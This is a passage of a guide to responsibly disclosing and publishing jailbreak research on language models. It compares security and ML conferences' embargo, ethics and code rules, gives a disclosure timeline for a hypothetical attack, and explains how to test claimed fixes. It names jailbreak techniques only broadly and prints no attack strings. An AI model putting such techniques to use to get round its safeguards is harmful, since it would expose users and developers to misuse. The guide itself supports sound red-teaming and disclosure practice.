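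| Conference | When must developers know? | Can an accepted paper wait? | Ethics statement | Code | Publicity during review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | No set date | Yes, until 11 August 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Expected, with an exception for "adversarial risk" | Talks, preprints and public disclosure allowed, but not publicity meant to identify the authors to reviewers |
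| IEEE S&P 2027 | By the rebuttal deadline | No, it goes online as soon as the final copy is in | Required | Strongly encouraged | Talks and preprints allowed, but wide advertising needs the chairs' consent |
| ACM CCS 2026 | No set date | Official publication is on the conference's first day | Required for work on real-world vulnerabilities | Required for experimental work, unless the authors justify withholding it | No rule in the call |
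| NeurIPS 2026 | As the system owner's procedure says | No embargo option given | Required checklist | Strongly encouraged | Preprints allowed, "aggressive advertising" not |
| ICML 2026 | No rule in the call | No embargo option given | Required impact statement | Encouraged, and counts in the decision | Talks and preprints allowed, but never advertised as an ICML submission |
| ICLR 2027 | No specific rule | No, and rejected papers become public too | Recommended where there are concerns | Encouraged | Preprints allowed |

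Anyone submitting to ACL, the main conference on language processing, should look up the same five points in its current call.

The conferences have different rules for ethics statements. In 2026, USENIX Security required authors to identify everyone the research could harm or benefit. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that authors start from this list whichever ethical theory they prefer. For a jailbreak, it would include the developer, companies that build on the model, their customers, and potential victims of misuse who have never used a chatbot. USENIX has made the statement optional for 2027 but still recommends the 2026 guidelines. ACM CCS follows the 2026 policy.

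IEEE S&P asks authors to describe what they have done about the vulnerability and how somebody could misuse a new attack tool. For papers with nothing special to report, ICML offers a standard sentence saying that the work has many possible consequences but none that needs highlighting. That sentence may suit a paper on faster training, but an attack paper should include a statement specific to the work.

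Submitting a paper also reveals the attack to reviewers, who promise confidentiality, but some of them work for AI developers. IEEE S&P's 2027 committee, for example, includes people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. If the authors haven't reported the jailbreak to an affected company, a rival's employee could read about it before that company's security team does.

A conference's submission system can leak papers. ACM CCS (2026) announced in January that intruders had used a flaw in HotCRP, the website that handles its submissions, to download about 500 papers and attachments. They didn't get the authors' names, but an attacker needs only the method. Reviewers can judge most attack papers without an attack string that works on a commercial model, so authors should leave it out of the submission.

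### Where the rules collide

A team's promise to a developer not to release its code can conflict with conference rules. USENIX's 2026 *Ethics and open science policy* says that USENIX may reject a paper, even after accepting it, if its authors do not share their code publicly. USENIX's call for papers for the same year was less strict and let authors explain why they couldn't share their code.

The 2027 USENIX call accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold material. Every paper must have an Open Science appendix that lists its code and data and says what will stay private. Authors should still show the private parts to reviewers if they can. USENIX will publish the paper only if they release everything that can be public, so a team that forgets to declare its code private at submission may later have to break a promise to withhold it or lose the paper. ACM CCS also accepts partial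 or redacted material, so a team could submit a version of the attack that works only on a small test model.

ICML's rules are harder to reconcile with such a promise. For accepted papers, ICML publishes the original submission and its supplementary files, so code uploaded for reviewers becomes public even if it is removed from the final version. To keep the code private, authors have to leave it out from the start and accept that this may count against them. ICLR also publishes uploaded code, but authors can wait until the discussion opens and post a link visible only to the reviewers and the people supervising them.

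ICLR causes a different problem for embargoes, because it eventually publishes every submission with the authors' names. If authors withdraw a paper after the deadline, ICLR names them at once and keeps the paper online. The chairs argue in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that people who ask for reviewers' time should be willing to put their names to the work. That is fair to reviewers, but authors then can't stop publication if a developer asks for another month.

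ICLR set its 2027 paper deadline for 25 September 2026 and the release of reviews for 5 November. Anyone with an account may comment during the discussion that follows, so authors should treat the paper as public from then. A 90-day embargo would end by 5 November only if they reported the jailbreak by 7 August, seven weeks before the paper was due.

Advance announcements can conflict with anonymous review. USENIX explicitly lets authors disclose vulnerabilities to the public while their paper is under review. IEEE S&P mentions only disclosure to vendors, so a team that wants to issue a public warning should ask the chairs first. Authors can probably post a bare notice on a personal website safely, but not run a press campaign.

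Read strictly, NeurIPS's rule gives developers too much control, because a company such as Anthropic, which wants to confirm any disclosure in writing first, could block a paper by never replying. But the handbook says only that authors "should" follow the owner's procedures, which leaves room for a team to publish if it reported the jailbreak, waited a reasonable time and can show the e-mails.

### A calendar for one attack

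The tester who reports a jailbreak on 1 March 2027 has missed the last submission deadline for USENIX Security 2027. Suppose another team finds a jailbreak of Model C in November 2026, early enough to submit.

| Date | What the team does | What happens if it slips |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2026 | Finds the jailbreak and starts testing it on other companies' models | Less time to test before the report |
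| 9 December | Reports it to every affected developer and proposes a 90-day embargo | The preprint moves back by the same number of days |
| 19 January 2027 | Registers the paper, with a fixed title and list of authors | The team misses this year's conference |
| 26 January | Submits the paper, on day 48 of the embargo | The team misses this year's conference |
| 29 January | Finishes uploading code and data for the reviewers | Reviewers judge the paper without them |
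| 9 March | Posts the preprint as the embargo ends, and learns whether USENIX has rejected the paper early | Little, because the review does not depend on the preprint |
| 8–15 April | Answers the reviewers | The reviewers decide without its answers |
| 6 May | Learns the decision | The team has less time to revise |
| 3 June | Sends in the final paper | USENIX may not publish it |
| 11 August | Presents the paper on the day USENIX releases it, or later that week | USENIX offers no longer embargo |

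To get the preprint announced on the evening of 9 March, the team has to submit it to arXiv between 2 p.m. on Monday 8 March and 2 p.m. on Tuesday, Eastern time. The authors' names will then be public while the paper is still under review. USENIX allows this, and the team can show that it was not trying to influence reviewers, because it chose the date with the developers in December.

A two-week extension for Model C's developer does no harm, because it moves the preprint to 23 March without changing the conference dates. A hold at arXiv does no harm either, as long as the team has a copy ready to post on its own website.

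Discovering another affected developer late is much worse. Suppose that on 15 February the team finds that the jailbreak also works on Model D. A fresh 90-day embargo would run until 16 May, but the team has already promised to publish on 9 March and can't change the paper that the reviewers are reading. It could publish the results for Model C on 9 March and withhold the method until 16 May, which is still more than two weeks before the final paper is due. If the team had discovered the problem in June, it would have had to ask the chairs whether it could remove the method from an accepted paper.

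The January deadline may also push the team to submit before it has tested enough models, because the next USENIX Security conference is a year later. The preprint doesn't depend on any conference, so a team that needs another month can still publish it in March and submit the paper elsewhere.

USENIX holds all second-round papers until August, but it normally publishes first-round papers after their final deadline, 14 January 2027, unless the authors ask it to hold them until August too. It accepts these requests until 11 February, but a team that wants more time should ask when it submits the final paper, because the paper could be online before 11 February. Delaying the paper doesn't protect anyone once a preprint has disclosed the method.

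### Whether the paper is worth writing

In 2025, a post on ICLR Blogposts argued that researchers should stop writing jailbreak papers that only raise success rates. It compared the field to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed for the best score at recognising pictures. According to the post, a typical paper takes models already known to be vulnerable to one method and shows that a variation works 5% more often. The variation may be a new fictional scenario or a new way of encoding the request, but it exploits the same weakness.

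The post argued that these improvements matter little, since researchers still tested defences with GCG, the automated attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, and not with its slightly better successors. It also argued that there is little value in showing that a small change to an attack defeats a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. It called for papers that break defences claimed to be robust, or that study new kinds of system, such as AI agents.

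Similarly, ACM CCS now treats papers that present collections of examples or trial-and-error probes as out of scope for its machine-learning track.

The post includes replies from colleagues. One is that people are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help them judge it. Another is that small projects bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to something bigger. The post's author largely agrees with the second reply, but would still send people to more promising problems where possible.

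A better reply starts from the post's own point that commercial systems are becoming more closed and harder to evaluate. A small variation that defeats a patched model may teach scientists nothing new, but it shows customers that the developer blocked one version of an attack without blocking the rest. Customers need to know that even if no conference would accept the paper, but they need only the result, the dates and the number of attempts, which the researcher can publish in a page. A paper that includes another working method to show a 5% improvement helps attackers more than it helps anyone else.

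### After the paper is out

When a developer says that it has fixed the jailbreak, the researcher should test the original attack and some close variations. A few failures prove little. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack that still works 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row. It takes about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Researchers who can't run that many tests should report "0 of 50 attempts" rather than say that the attack no longer works.

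New models need testing too, because a fix may not carry over. Researchers can reasonably test each major release from the affected developers for the first year, and say in the paper when the testing will stop. If the attack works on a new model, the researcher should tell the developer the same day. A few days' notice gives the developer a chance to block the attack before a new announcement draws attention to it. A long embargo would achieve little, because the method is already public.

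The preprint is the best place to record these results, because authors can replace it whenever they like. Each replacement goes through arXiv's moderation and announcement schedule, and after the fifth version authors may post only one a week. The team that attacked Model C might add this to the first page:

> **Note added 14 September 2027.** On 10 September the attack failed in all 300 attempts on Model C version 6. It succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts on version 7, released in August, and we told the developer the same day. In the first version, we said that the attack defeated every filter on Model C. It defeated two of the three, and we have corrected the abstract.

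The note distinguishes a result that has gone out of date from a claim that was never true. Both need an update, but only the second is an error. The team should write directly to those who relied on it: the developers, anyone who received the withheld material, and journalists who repeated the claim. A date in the original abstract, such as "as of March 2027", keeps some claims from becoming false when a new model comes out.

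Conference papers are harder to correct than preprints. NeurIPS allows minor changes for a short time after the conference. ICML lets authors revise the paper until a fixed deadline, then publishes the last version in its proceedings. The final conference paper should therefore direct readers to the preprint for later results.
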